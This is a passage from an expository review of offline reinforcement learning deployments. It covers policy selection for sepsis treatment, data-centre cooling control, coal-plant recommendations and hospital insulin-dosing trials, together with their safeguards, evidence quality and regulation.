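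In the two disputed states, the policy always gives a diuretic, while clinicians gave one about a third of the time. These patients had signs of mild kidney trouble, which may be why clinicians hesitated. If clinicians gave the drug mainly to patients who looked well enough to tolerate it, those patients' better survival would make the drug look more useful than it is.

Lee and colleagues also removed parts of the pipeline and reported the worst resulting policy. With only one data split and one definition of the state, estimated mortality rose to 7.5%, above the clinicians' rate. Removing only one of these two safeguards gave 6.0% or 6.2%, but the study's text and table are inconsistent about which figure is which. Without deferral, no policy met the limit on effective sample size. The comparison somewhat favors the full pipeline, because its 5.7% is the main result, apparently from a single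 run, while the other figures are the worst of several. All these figures are estimates from records.

### Spending a small number of real trials

If some real trials are possible, the policies can also learn from them. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to divide a fixed number of real steps between finding the best candidate policy and training it further (fine-tuning). The policy that performs best at the start may not be the best one to keep training, because one that starts badly may improve quickly.

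Their method gives each candidate one round of fine-tuning and testing. It then fits a straight line to each policy's recent scores, extends the line with a margin for uncertainty, and gives the next round to the policy with the best prospect of beating the highest score so far. They tested it with 16 candidates (four algorithms with four settings each) on 23 simulated datasets, with a million steps for each dataset. In the table, 0 is the score of random actions, and 100 is the best score possible with advance knowledge of how every candidate would develop.

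| Use of the real steps | Average score |
|---|---|
| Choose the best trained policy, without fine-tuning | 28.6 |
| Fine-tune all 16 equally | 63.1 |
| Fine-tune one picked at random | 64.3 |
| Choose and fine-tune together | 82.3 |

With 750,000 steps, the combined method scored 76.6 and was still well ahead. It did worst on a swimming robot (64.6) and a four-legged one (53.6). Policies for these robots can go a long time without improving, so the method may use up its steps looking for one that does. The method also has its own setting, the number of recent scores in the line, and changing it lowered the average by 1.3 to 5.6 points.

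A million steps is a small number only for a simulated robot. On the heparin ward, with 20 decisions per patient, a million steps would take 50,000 patients, and the first round for all 16 candidates would take 4,000. As with Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's measure, harm during the search would not lower the scores. The method suits systems where an hour of poor control does little harm and can be reversed.

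### What a stable method leaves open

Most of this selection is unnecessary when a method has hyperparameter stability, meaning that its real performance changes little across plausible settings. Regret can't exceed the performance gap between the best and worst settings. In the earlier example, method B scored between 65 and 75, so regret would be at most 10 points even if the selection score were useless. With method A, which scored between 20 and 90, regret could reach 70 points.

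However, stability is hard to confirm from logs. If FQE estimates similar values for policies trained with 50 different settings, the policies may really perform similarly, or FQE's estimates may all be wrong in the same way, as they were with the binned insulin records. Evidence of stability therefore still comes from simulators. This evidence also doesn't cover choices outside the tested settings, such as the reward, the length of a time step or the grouping of patients into states.

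Someone must also decide whether to deploy any policy at all. Selection always produces a winner, and regret compares it only with the other candidates. If the heparin ward had trained only the five worst policies in the table, a perfect ranking would put the one that keeps 50% of patients in range first. Choosing it would give zero regret, even though that result is 15 percentage points worse than what the ward's clinicians already achieve.

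Current practice should therefore be on the list of candidates, but comparing a policy with it requires accurate scores as well as a good ranking. If every learned policy's score is 20 points too high, their order doesn't change, but the 50% policy seems to reach 70% and beat the clinicians. Choosing the highest of many scores also favours policies that scored well by luck, as with the AI Clinician's 500 candidates. Lee and colleagues kept the 2019 patients out of the selection because fresh records can correct for that luck. Such records cannot correct for confounding or a badly chosen reward, and the team treats its retrospective result as a reason to test the diuretic policy prospectively, not to start using it.

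## Running in closed loop: data-centre cooling

A policy runs in *closed loop* when its actions go straight to the equipment and so change the readings it receives next. The agent at the water treatment plant only predicted those readings. In 2024, a policy trained entirely on old logs controlled the air-cooling units in two rooms of a commercial data centre in China. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* that it made cooling 14% to 21% more energy-efficient, with no temperature violations in more than 2,000 hours of operation.

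### The rooms, the records and the reward

Chillers and cooling towers send cold water to air-cooling units at the sides of each server room. A fan in each unit blows cooled air into the cold aisles between the racks. The servers draw in this air and blow it out warm into the hot aisles, and it then returns to the units. Every five minutes, the policy sets each unit's fan speed and water valve. Room A has 11 units and Room B has 10, so each action consists of 22 numbers in Room A and 20 in Room B. The policy does not control the chillers, pumps or towers.

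The state has about 80 numbers, including temperatures and humidity in the aisles and racks, air and water temperatures at each unit, and the power the servers draw. Server power is an outside disturbance, like those in NeoRL-2's simulated tasks.

The logs cover 20 months for Room A (about 180,000 five-minute records) and 15 months for Room B (about 140,000). PID controllers ran the units throughout, and their temperature targets rarely changed, so the recorded fan speeds and valve openings cover a narrow range. Meta's *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes the usual alternative, training in a simulator to avoid overheating real servers. Zhan and colleagues did not use one because they considered simulators of server rooms too inaccurate.

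Their reward for each step is

$$r = r_0 - \beta_1\sum_m f_m^3 - \beta_2\sum_n \ln\!\left(1+e^{T_n-\rho_T}\right) - \beta_3\sum_m o_m - \beta_4\sum_m \ln\!\left(1+e^{L_m-\rho_L}\right),$$

where $f_m$ and $o_m$ are the fan speed and valve opening of unit $m$, $T_n$ is the temperature at cold-aisle sensor $n$, and $L_m$ is the temperature of the air leaving the unit. The cold-aisle limit $\rho_T$ is 25°C, and $\rho_L$ is a similar limit for the leaving air. The constant $r_0$ keeps the reward positive.

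The fan term is cubed because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed. Two fans at half speed move roughly as much air as one at full speed but use a quarter of the power, so a policy that sets all the units together can save energy by spreading the airflow across them.

With temperatures in degrees Celsius, the unweighted cold-aisle penalty is 0.05 at 22°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 3.05 at 28°C. It discourages high temperatures before they reach the limit, but a large enough energy saving could in principle outweigh the penalty for a violation.

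### When a model ignores the actions

A model trained on logs in which the actions vary little can predict well and still be useless for control. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in work by DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, who ran chiller plants at a university and a commercial building. The existing rule-based controller had kept many settings constant, so models trained on its logs could predict outcomes from the state alone and often ignored the actions.

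An ordinary measure of prediction error did not reveal the fault, so the researchers wrote tests based on engineering knowledge and past data. For example, two chillers should use more energy than one at a cooling load of 200 tons, but less at 800 tons (a ton is about 3.5 kW). They then removed inputs until the model responded correctly to the actions. The model still failed to capture some relationships, such as the effect of the number of water pumps. To capture these, they discarded the old controller's logs and trained only on data from the new policy's own operation, although the old logs were about ten times as large.

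Their policy was retrained every day and improved its data coverage by sometimes trying actions with uncertain outcomes. Zhan and colleagues instead tried to make up for missing coverage by building physical structure into the model.

### Two kinds of physical structure

The model uses a map of the room. It is a graph network whose links connect neighbouring sensors and join each cooling unit to the sensors it affects. It applies the same learned function at many points of the graph, so records from one unit can improve predictions for another. For example, if one fan has run at 60% speed and another only at 75%, the first fan's records can improve predictions for the second at 60%. If no fan has ever run as slowly as 50%, sharing records provides no evidence about that speed.

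The other is a form of time-reversal symmetry, the principle that the basic laws of physics also hold when time runs backwards. It enters the method as follows:

1. An encoder turns the state and action into compact codes, $z_s$ and $z_a$.
2. A forward model $f$ predicts how the state code will change over the next step.
3. A reverse model $g$ starts from the next state and the same action, and predicts the change back to the earlier state.
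4. Training penalises any failure of the two changes to cancel: $\ell = \left\| f(z_s,z_a) + g\big(z_s+f(z_s,z_a),\, z_a\big)\right\|^2$.
5. The algorithm learns a Q-function on the codes and chooses a policy that maximises $wQ - \|\pi(s)-a\|^2 - \ell$, averaged over the records.

Suppose the forward model predicts that a fan speed will cool an aisle from 22.0°C to 21.6°C. Starting from 21.6°C, the reverse model should predict a rise of 0.4°C. If it predicts a rise of only 0.1°C, the two predictions are inconsistent, and the algorithm penalizes the policy for choosing that speed. The middle term in step 5 also keeps the policy near the recorded actions, as in TD3BC. Zhan and colleagues still had to tune the weight $w$ to set how cautious the policy would be.

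A server room does not strictly obey time-reversal symmetry, since heat doesn't flow back from cold water to hot air by itself. Cheng, Zhan and colleagues (2023), who introduced the method in *Look Beneath the Surface*, acknowledged that friction and irreversible actions break the strict version. Their extended version requires only that the model can infer the earlier state from the next state and the action, which is a weaker and safer assumption than reversible physics. In *An Investigation of Time Reversal Symmetry in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), adding time-reversed steps to the training data hindered learning in some irreversible tasks, because the added steps were physically impossible.

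Two models can also agree when both are wrong. If $f$ and $g$ predicted no change for unfamiliar fan speeds, $\ell$ would be zero. The check could therefore miss the fault that Luo and colleagues found, in which a model's predictions don't depend on the actions.

Cheng and colleagues found that the method did much better than other offline algorithms on D4RL datasets cut to as little as 1% of their original size. For the cooling system, both the graph and the symmetry term reduced prediction errors on Room B's data. The symmetry term also improved the energy efficiency of policies in a small test room. However, the test room's logs covered a wider range of actions than the data centre's, so this comparison does not show how well the term compensates for narrow logs.

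### What happened in the server rooms

The data centre hosts servers for a large video-sharing website. Its operator first let the policy control four units in each room, then six, then all of them. Before each policy took control, Zhan and colleagues checked it with off-policy evaluation and inspected its proposed actions.

They measured efficiency as the energy used by the air-cooling units divided by the energy used by the servers. Lower is better.

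| Control | Dates in 2024 | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5 and 6 May, daytime | 4.42% and 4.32% | 6.03% and 6.04% |
| Policy, four units | 7 to 9 May, daytime | 3.62% to 3.68% | 5.16% to 5.19% |
| Policy, six units | 23 to 29 September | 3.63% | 5.06% |
| Policy, all units | 30 October to 12 November | 3.40% | 4.85% |

The May results are the easiest to trust because they compare similar hours on neighbouring days with similar server loads. They show a reduction of 14% to 18%, which is physically plausible. If Room A's units shared the power equally, the four under the policy would have had to use about half as much as before, and a fan's power use falls by about half when it slows by about a fifth. In a separate two-day comparison, the policy did mostly lower fan speeds, and it opened the water valves slightly wider.

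The largest reductions, 21% and 20%, compare autumn days and nights with a few daytime hours in May, so season and time of day could explain part of the difference. Zhan and colleagues also compared the hours just before and after the policy took over all the units. The ratio fell in both rooms, while the temperature of the incoming water and the speed of the water pumps stayed about the same. This supports a real saving under full control, but the evidence comes from only one switch in each room.

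In a longer test, the policy controlled four units in Room B for 14 days, followed by 14 days of PID control. The policy's ratio was lower at every server load, and the advantage grew as the load rose. In another episode, the load on one rack dropped sharply and then rose again. A unit under the policy promptly changed its fan speed and valve, while a unit under PID control didn't change its fan speed and barely moved its valve. The policy receives the servers' power use as an input, so it can respond before the aisle warms up.

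The cold aisles stayed below 25°C under both controllers in the 14-day test. No violations in 2,000 hours is a good record, but if violations occur at random, the true rate could still be as high as one every 670 hours, or about 13 a year, at 95% confidence. There is less evidence for full control, because the comparisons in the table include only about 79 hours with every unit under the policy.

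The data centre's operators would not risk trying rival algorithms, so Zhan and colleagues ran them in the test room, which had 22 servers, one cooling unit and a stricter cold-aisle limit of 22°C. Each method ran for six hours at each of three loads. CQL saved energy but let the cold aisle exceed the limit. Its pessimism could not prevent this, because an action that appears often in the data can still leave a room too warm. The new method was the most efficient overall and stayed within the limit. It still stayed within the limit, with little change in efficiency, when the researchers multiplied the weight on cold-aisle temperature by five and by ten. This is direct evidence that the method is stable to changes in one hyperparameter, but it comes from a single run at each value and load.

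### How far the savings carry over

The reported percentage saving applies only to the air-cooling units, which use 4% to 6% as much energy as the servers. The largest reductions are about 5 kW in Room A and 7 kW in Room B, or roughly 1% of the servers' consumption. Zhan and colleagues write that cooling typically uses 30% to 40% of a data centre's energy, so most cooling energy is evidently used outside these units. If their site is typical, the policy saved at most 2% to 3% of all cooling energy.

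The baseline was the site's default PID control, and some of its fans ran at nearly constant speed for long periods. An engineer might have got part of the saving by slowing the fans and opening the valves a little. A retuned controller would have made a more informative baseline, for the same reason that a trial of the vasopressin rule needs a fixed early threshold. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes early learned cooling systems whose savings, in the low double digits, were also measured against manually configured baselines.

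Luo and colleagues used a stronger design. Trane tuned its rule-based controller before the trials, which lasted three months at each site. The learned policy and the controller ran on alternate days, and the researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and building loads. The learned policy saved about 9% of the whole chiller plant's energy at one site and 13% at the other. These percentages are smaller than those in the Chinese server rooms, but they apply to a much larger share of the cooling energy.

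The two systems also saved most under different conditions. Trane's buildings benefited most at low loads, possibly because equipment running near its maximum output leaves the controller few options. In the Chinese data centre, the advantage grew with server load. An operator therefore can't assume that either pattern, or either percentage, will hold elsewhere.

Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one commercial site. Global Data Solutions supported the experiments, helped fund the work and employed four of the authors. Zhan and colleagues also use their project page to recruit for an industrial AI start-up. None of this makes the measurements wrong, but a test by an outside team, with alternating days and a meter on the whole cooling plant, would be stronger evidence than more hours of testing by the same team. Earlier claims in this field met similar doubts. *Digital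 Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that critics faulted Google's 2016 report of a 40% cut in cooling energy for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

### Safeguards around the policy

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) lists the protections Google added when it moved from giving its operators recommendations to controlling the cooling directly. The table compares Google's and Trane's protections with those that Zhan and colleagues report.

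| Safeguard | Chinese data centre | Google and Trane |
|---|---|---|
| Action limits | Each fan and valve's full range, 0 to 100% | 59 rules on actions at Trane's sites; two separate checks at Google |
| Operator override | None described | Google's operators can end AI control at any time |
| Fallback | Other units stayed on PID until the policy controlled the whole room | Automatic return to the existing rules |
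| Gradual extension | Four units, then six, then all | Google began with advice, then allowed direct control in a narrow range |
| Unfamiliar states | No monitor described during operation | Both systems avoid actions with uncertain predictions |

The Chinese data centre may have had protections not described in the paper. Zhan and colleagues say that penalties in the reward may not be enough to ensure safety in some special conditions. They filter out faulty sensor data and smooth the policy's output by averaging its last five actions. Smoothing prevents abrupt changes but slows the response. When the policy calls for a new fan speed, the fan moves a fifth of the way immediately and takes another 20 minutes to reach it.

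Trane's system shows how a limit can work as a filter instead of a penalty. At each step, it considers up to 100,000 permitted actions. Several neural networks predict the result of each, and the system rejects an action unless

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u,$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction, $\sigma$ is the spread between the networks and $u$ is the limit. Take a limit of 25°C and $\alpha = 2$. An action with a predicted temperature of 24.2°C passes if the spread is 0.3 degrees but fails if it is 0.6. Among the remaining actions, the system usually picks the one with the lowest energy use, again allowing for uncertainty. If no safe action remains, it returns control to the building's rules, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains.

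The filter can fail when its predictions are wrong, and temperatures and flows at Trane's sites sometimes went outside their limits, at about the same rate as under the old controller. Some combinations of rules also left no permitted action, so engineers had to find out which rules the building really required.

For the Chinese system, it would be good practice to add a tested override, an automatic return to PID control when a temperature nears its limit, and an alarm for unfamiliar conditions. Disagreement between the forward and reverse models could trigger this alarm, since the software already computes it in training. Because the models can agree and both be wrong, the alarm should also compare live readings with the range in the logs and the model's recent forecasts.

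As a further precaution, operators can run the policy in *shadow mode*, feeding it live data and logging its decisions without carrying them out. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, places this stage after tests on physical hardware and before a phased introduction. Shadow mode can expose dangerous recommendations and faulty data feeds, but not how the room would respond, so operators still need to watch closely the first units the policy controls.

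### DeepThermal's recommendations to operators

Xianyuan Zhan had earlier led the development of an offline RL system for four coal-fired power plants in China. The system, described in *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021), was trained on one to two years of logs from each plant, covering more than 800 sensors and about 100 controls, such as air valves and coal feeders. Its reward combined combustion efficiency, weighted at 0.8, with lower nitrogen oxide emissions. It treated safety limits as separate costs.

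DeepThermal also uses physical structure. It learns a simulator from the logs, with linked parts for grinding coal, burning it and making steam, so that predictions follow the order of the real process. The policy trains on a mixture of real and simulated steps. To limit reliance on the simulator, the method adds small random changes to each input and discards the step if the prediction varies too much. Among the remaining steps, it reduces the reward for those that look unlike the logs.

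The policy displayed recommended settings, coloured by how far the current settings departed from them, and human operators made the adjustments. In tests of one to two hours at two of the plants, combustion efficiency peaked 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points above its starting value. A gain of half a point could save a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. But efficiency fluctuates anyway, so the highest reading in a test will tend to exceed the first even if nothing has improved. The tests had no comparison period without the recommendations.

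### Why cooling reached automatic control

Hidden confounding is a smaller problem in cooling logs than in hospital records, because a PID controller acts only on sensor readings and the logs can contain all of them. Operators who change a temperature target by hand can reintroduce some confounding. The main obstacle is coverage, which engineers can partly address with known physics or a cautious trial.

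Trials are also easier to run. Changing a fan's speed has a measurable effect within minutes, whereas the stroke registry recorded patients' disability only after three months. If an aisle starts to warm, the fan can speed up again before the heat damages the servers. The same room can run under the policy one day and PID control the next, but a patient's septic shock can't be repeated to compare treatments. The old controller also stays in place and can take over. The coal plants had dense measurements and quick feedback too, but a bad furnace setting can be disastrous, and the operators there stayed in control.

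Gazi and colleagues observe that deep RL has mostly succeeded where conditions change little and an algorithm can practise extensively, in the real system or an accurate simulator. The server-room policy had no such practice, though a reversible trial on four units partly made up for this. Conditions also change in cooling systems. Luo and colleagues found that chillers lost efficiency as deposits built up and that temperature sensors drifted until someone recalibrated them. Zhan and colleagues suggest retraining on new logs every few months. Each retraining produces a different policy, which needs its own checks and cautious start even if the previous policy ran safely.

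## From records to patients: insulin dosing in hospital

An insulin injection cannot be undone, and some types of insulin act for a whole day. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can lead to seizures or coma. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, describe one of the few RL policies trained on old records and then used with hospital patients. They tested the system, called RL-DITR, in stages, ending with a trial in 16 patients whose doctors could reject any dose it recommended. Researchers from the same hospital also ran a larger randomised trial of a different system, which imitates doctors and does not use reinforcement learning.

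### A learned patient and a reward for glucose

The training and test records come from 12,981 inpatients with type 2 diabetes at two Shanghai hospitals and cover almost 120,000 days of treatment. Wang and colleagues divided each day into seven periods around meals and bedtime, and treated each period as one step. The system consists of two neural networks, a *patient model* and a policy. The patient model predicts the next state and glucose level from a patient's history and a proposed dose. The policy proposes a dose of 1 to 40 units, receives the predicted result and proposes the next dose, so it can learn without treating a real patient.

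The reward depends only on the glucose reading $b$, in mg/dL. It is −1 below 70 (3.9 mmol/L), and otherwise

$$r(b) = 1 - \frac{\min\left\{15.5,\; 10\left[1.509\left((\ln b)^{1.084} - 5.381\right)\right]^2\right\}}{7.75}.$$

The published formula has a bracket in a different place, which would make the reward −1 at every glucose level. The version above gives 0 at both ends of the target range, 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L, so it is probably the intended one. The reward peaks at 1 when glucose is about 6.2 mmol/L and is −1 from about 12.1 mmol/L upwards.

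The reward never falls below −1, so a reading of 2.0, which is an emergency, is penalized no more than one of 3.8. A day with six readings of 6.2 and one of 2.0 has a total reward of 5, while a day with seven steady readings of 8.5, all within the target range, has a total of only about 4. Maximizing reward alone would therefore lead the policy to choose the day with the emergency.

Training therefore relies on doctors' past decisions as well. The policy minimises

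$$L = -\sum_t R_t \log \pi(a_t|s_t) \;-\; \varepsilon_1 \sum_t \hat R_t \log \pi(\hat a_t|s_t) \;+\; \varepsilon_2\, L_{\text{SL}}(a_t,\hat a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the dose the doctor gave, $\hat a_t$ is the dose the policy recommends, and $R_t$ and $\hat R_t$ are the discounted rewards that follow. The first term is behaviour cloning that gives more weight to doses followed by good glucose levels. The second does the same for doses tried on the patient model. The third penalises the distance between the policy's dose and the doctor's, and is the system's form of pessimism. Both weights were 1. This pulls the policy towards doses that doctors gave but sets no hard limit.

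On the ward, the software compares several plans for the next seven steps, or one day, and recommends the one with the highest predicted value. Choosing this way again favours plans for which the patient model predicts too high a value.

The patient model's glucose predictions were off by 2.1 mmol/L on average in the internal test set and 2.3 in the external one. The target range is only 6.1 mmol/L wide. If the model predicts 5.5 and the true value is 2.1 lower, the patient has hypoglycaemia. As with the cooling models, even accurate predictions wouldn't show that the model responds correctly to a change in dose.

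### Tests on records and on paper

| Stage | Cases | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose prediction | About 42,000 internal and 32,000 external doses | Doses that doctors gave | Average difference of 1.10 and 1.20 units |
| Internal review | 40 patients, 226 doses | 15 physicians | Average distance from an expert panel's doses of 1.18 units |
| External review | 40 cases from another hospital | Treating physicians' plans | Experts preferred the AI plan in 64.2% of comparisons |
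| Bedside review | 20 patients, 40 plans | None | Doctors adopted 77.5% of plans at the second review |
| Feasibility trial | 16 patients | None | Mean glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L |

The policy would score perfectly on the first test by copying the doctors exactly, so a small difference from their doses shows only that it is unlikely to recommend something bizarre. Wang and colleagues also found that glucose control was best in patients whose dose was close to the policy's recommendation. This is the same pattern as the AI Clinician's U-shaped curve, and it is open to the same objection.

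The internal review used a better standard, the doses chosen by three senior specialists who did not know which plans came from the software. Junior physicians' doses differed from the panel's by 1.46 units on average, intermediate physicians' by 1.27 and senior physicians' by 0.95. The software's average difference fell between those of the intermediate and senior groups. But the panel worked at Zhongshan Hospital, which also supplied training records, so part of the software's agreement with the panel may reflect that hospital's habits.

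For the external review, three experts compared the software's plans with those of endocrinologists at a non-teaching hospital that had supplied no training data. They rated both sets about equally for safety and effectiveness, but preferred the software's when they had to choose. At least two weeks later they repeated the comparison and preferred the software's plans in 65.8% of cases. The repeat showed that the experts were consistent, but not whether the plans they preferred would have given better results. Neither review could reveal adverse events, because no patient received the doses under review.

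### Sixteen patients and no control group

Zhongshan Hospital connected the software to its live records in November 2021. In May 2022, three endocrinologists reviewed 40 consecutive plans at the bedside, and patients received the plans the doctors adopted. The doctors judged about 70% of the plans acceptable at first. Wang and colleagues report only ratings and adoption from this stage, so it tested whether the software fitted into the ward's work but did not measure patient benefit.

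The feasibility trial ran from June to October 2022 and enrolled adults admitted to improve their glucose control, excluding those with dangerous complications or planned surgery. Doctors confirmed or rejected the recommended doses twice a day for up to five days, and adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. The share of time in the target range rose from 61.4% in the first 24 hours to 85.5% in the last 24, while time below the range hardly changed, from 1.2% to 1.3%. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia or high glucose with ketosis (a build-up of acids called ketones). With 16 patients, though, the true rate of severe events could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence.

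The fall in glucose is weak evidence that the software worked, because these patients had come to hospital for treatment that would lower it and were eating standard hospital meals. When Wang and colleagues calculated how many patients they needed, they assumed that doctors adjusting insulin without the software would lower mean glucose by 2.5 mmol/L from a starting level of 11. In the trial, it fell by the same amount, from 11.1 to 8.6.

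### A randomised trial of an imitator

Wang and colleagues called for a large, multicentre randomised trial. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a multicentre trial by some of the same researchers, but that trial began before the RL-DITR trial and tested a different system, iNCDSS. According to the trial's *Study protocol*, iNCDSS uses XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, to mimic the doses that senior endocrinologists would choose. It is therefore close to behaviour cloning, the baseline that an RL method ought to beat.

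The imitator had already done well in a small trial without a control group. *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, in which 23 patients received the imitator's recommended doses for about a week. Their typical daily glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L, a larger drop than with RL-DITR, though over a longer period.

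Ying and colleagues randomly assigned 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals to iNCDSS or to senior endocrinologists with more than ten years' experience. Doctors in the iNCDSS group reviewed its advice each morning. Over five days, glucose was in range 76.4% of the time with iNCDSS and 73.6% with the senior doctors alone. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 8.0.

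The trial tested for *non-inferiority*, meaning that the new treatment is not worse than the old by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin here was six points, or about 86 minutes a day. The lower end of the interval was a shortfall of about 39 minutes a day, so the trial showed non-inferiority. The interval also includes zero, so the trial did not show that iNCDSS was better. Neither group had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis, a dangerous form of ketosis. Having no cases among the 75 patients in the iNCDSS group is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

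These percentages are averages over five days, so RL-DITR's 85.5% on the last day is not comparable with them. If its patients' time in range rose steadily, their average was about 73%. Researchers could test whether reinforcement learning adds anything by randomising patients to RL-DITR or iNCDSS. If patients varied as much as Ying and colleagues observed, a trial of about 350 would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. Glucose responds within hours, so this trial would be far smaller than one designed to detect a reduction in deaths from septic shock.

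Another trial, *A Randomized Clinical Trial for Meal Bolus Decision Using Learning-based Control* (2024), found that software advice on mealtime doses was non-inferior to physicians' best care. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, searched for randomised trials up to July 2026 and included seven, five of them in type 1 diabetes. None of the seven showed an increase in severe hypoglycaemia, though one had only six participants. The systems ranged from dose calculators to automatic pumps, so a good result for one is weak evidence about another.

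Two more trials were under way at their latest registry updates. In *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Insulin System in Type 2 Diabetes in General Wards*, Shanghai Zhongshan Hospital plans to randomise 140 patients outside specialist diabetes wards. The registry entry does not name the algorithm and still lists the trial as recruiting, although the hospital had expected to finish in March 2026. In *Validation of Insulin Dose Prediction Model Based on Artificial Intelligence Algorithm*, Sun Yat-sen University plans to compare a neural network with clinicians in 400 inpatients on insulin pumps.

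### When a doctor can say no

Once a doctor can reject the advice, the patient's treatment no longer follows the learned policy alone. Let $q(s,a)$ be the probability that the doctor accepts a recommended dose $a$ in state $s$, and let $\pi_c$ describe what the doctor prescribes after rejecting one. The combined policy is

$$\pi_{\text{team}}(a|s) = \pi(a|s)\,q(s,a) + \pi_c(a|s)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s)\left[1-q(s,a')\right].$$

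A trial measures the value of $\pi_{\text{team}}$, so the result can change if other doctors use the same software but accept different doses. The formula also assumes that a rejected recommendation doesn't affect what the doctor prescribes instead, which may be untrue if the doctor chooses a dose close to the recommended one.

Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations on each of two wards, and 50 on each ward would cause hypoglycaemia.

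| | Specialist ward | Busy general ward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful recommendations rejected | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Sound recommendations rejected | 40 of 950 | 5 of 950 |
| Adoption rate | 92% | 99% |
| Harmful doses given | 10 | 45 |

The ward with the higher adoption rate gives more than four times as many harmful doses. Its doctors rely too much on the software, a problem known as *automation bias*. A high adoption rate can mean that the advice is good or that nobody is checking it carefully.

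In the iNCDSS trial, doctors adopted 752 of 760 recommendations. The good glucose control suggests that most of the advice was sound for those patients. Because doctors rejected so few recommendations, the trial came close to testing the algorithm acting alone, though with strict limits on who could enter. As a further safeguard, two independent chief physicians reviewed the software's regimen if a patient's glucose rose above 20 mmol/L or fell below 3.0. If they did not endorse it, the patient would leave the study and receive ordinary treatment.

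The endocrinologists in RL-DITR's bedside review repeated it after working with the system for at least two weeks. Their adoption of its advice rose to 77.5%, an increase that Wang and colleagues put at 31.25% and interpret as growing trust. The model was version 1.0 throughout, so an update can't explain the rise. The doctors may have learned when the software was right, or they may have become less critical. Patients' results after accepted and rejected advice could help show which happened, but the study does not report them.

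Even those results would be confounded if doctors accepted advice selectively, for example if they mostly rejected it for frail patients. Ying and colleagues avoided this problem in their main analysis by comparing all patients in the groups they were randomly assigned to, including those whose doctors rejected a dose.

Researchers can measure over-reliance directly by showing doctors deliberately poor recommendations in written cases, where no patient is at risk. The sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues came close to this, though without the pressure of a ward round.

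### Moving to another hospital

Two of the three hospitals in the iNCDSS trial had supplied no records for training the system. This is encouraging evidence that the system can work in hospitals it wasn't trained on, but all three trial hospitals belong to or work with one Shanghai university, and 149 patients are too few to compare the sites reliably.

RL-DITR's training patients were 92% Han Chinese, and the hospitals gave them uniform meals. The patient model could therefore learn little about how different food changes the need for insulin. At a hospital where patients choose their meals, an unrecorded large dinner could make the usual dose too small one evening and too large the next. Wang and colleagues tried the system on records of 27 outpatients and it produced recommendations, but they list outpatient use and other ethnic groups as needing further study.

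A new hospital could repeat the stages in a shorter form. It would first use its own records to check how well the model predicts glucose, separately for each type of insulin and for patients with poor kidney function, who clear insulin slowly. The software would then run in shadow mode so that staff could catch errors such as wrong units. Next, doctors would use it while the hospital closely monitored low glucose and recorded why they rejected any recommendation. A hospital with fewer specialists would also need to test how well its doctors catch bad advice, because the original trial results partly reflected that ability.

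### Reporting standards and legal rules

Wang and colleagues planned their staged evaluation with reference to DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for reporting the early clinical evaluation of AI decision support. It covers the stage between tests on records and large trials. Researchers who follow it report errors, changes to the software, and when and why users departed from the system's advice. The RL-DITR paper gives the software version, adoption rates and doctors' satisfaction, but not why doctors rejected about a tenth of the recommendations. DECIDE-AI covers only reporting, so a study can follow it fully and still find that a system is unsafe.

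In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software must meet four conditions to qualify, and that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its interpretation of them on 6 January 2026. One condition excludes software that analyses medical images or certain signals, including those from devices that test samples such as blood. Another requires that clinicians be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

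The revision relaxed the FDA's treatment of software that gives a single recommendation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) reports that the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the other conditions are met, but that the agency does not define the phrase. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* adds that the FDA removed its discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions, which it had previously considered when judging whether software only supports a clinician.

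RL-DITR would fit this exemption poorly. It recommends a single dose, but more than one is usually reasonable: in its evaluation, doses within 20% of the experts' choice counted as clinical agreement. Doctors would also find it hard to review how a neural network's hidden state led to 14 units instead of 10. If RL-DITR did qualify, the new policy would rely more on the doctor's scrutiny, with less attention to whether that scrutiny works.

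The European Union's 2017 Medical Device Regulation classifies software that informs treatment decisions by the harm those decisions could cause. Such software is in class IIa or higher, which requires an outside assessment, and in class III if a decision could cause death or irreversible harm. The regulation has no general exemption for advice that a doctor can check. The EU's 2024 AI Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and override the output. This requirement was not due to apply to AI in medical devices before August 2027.

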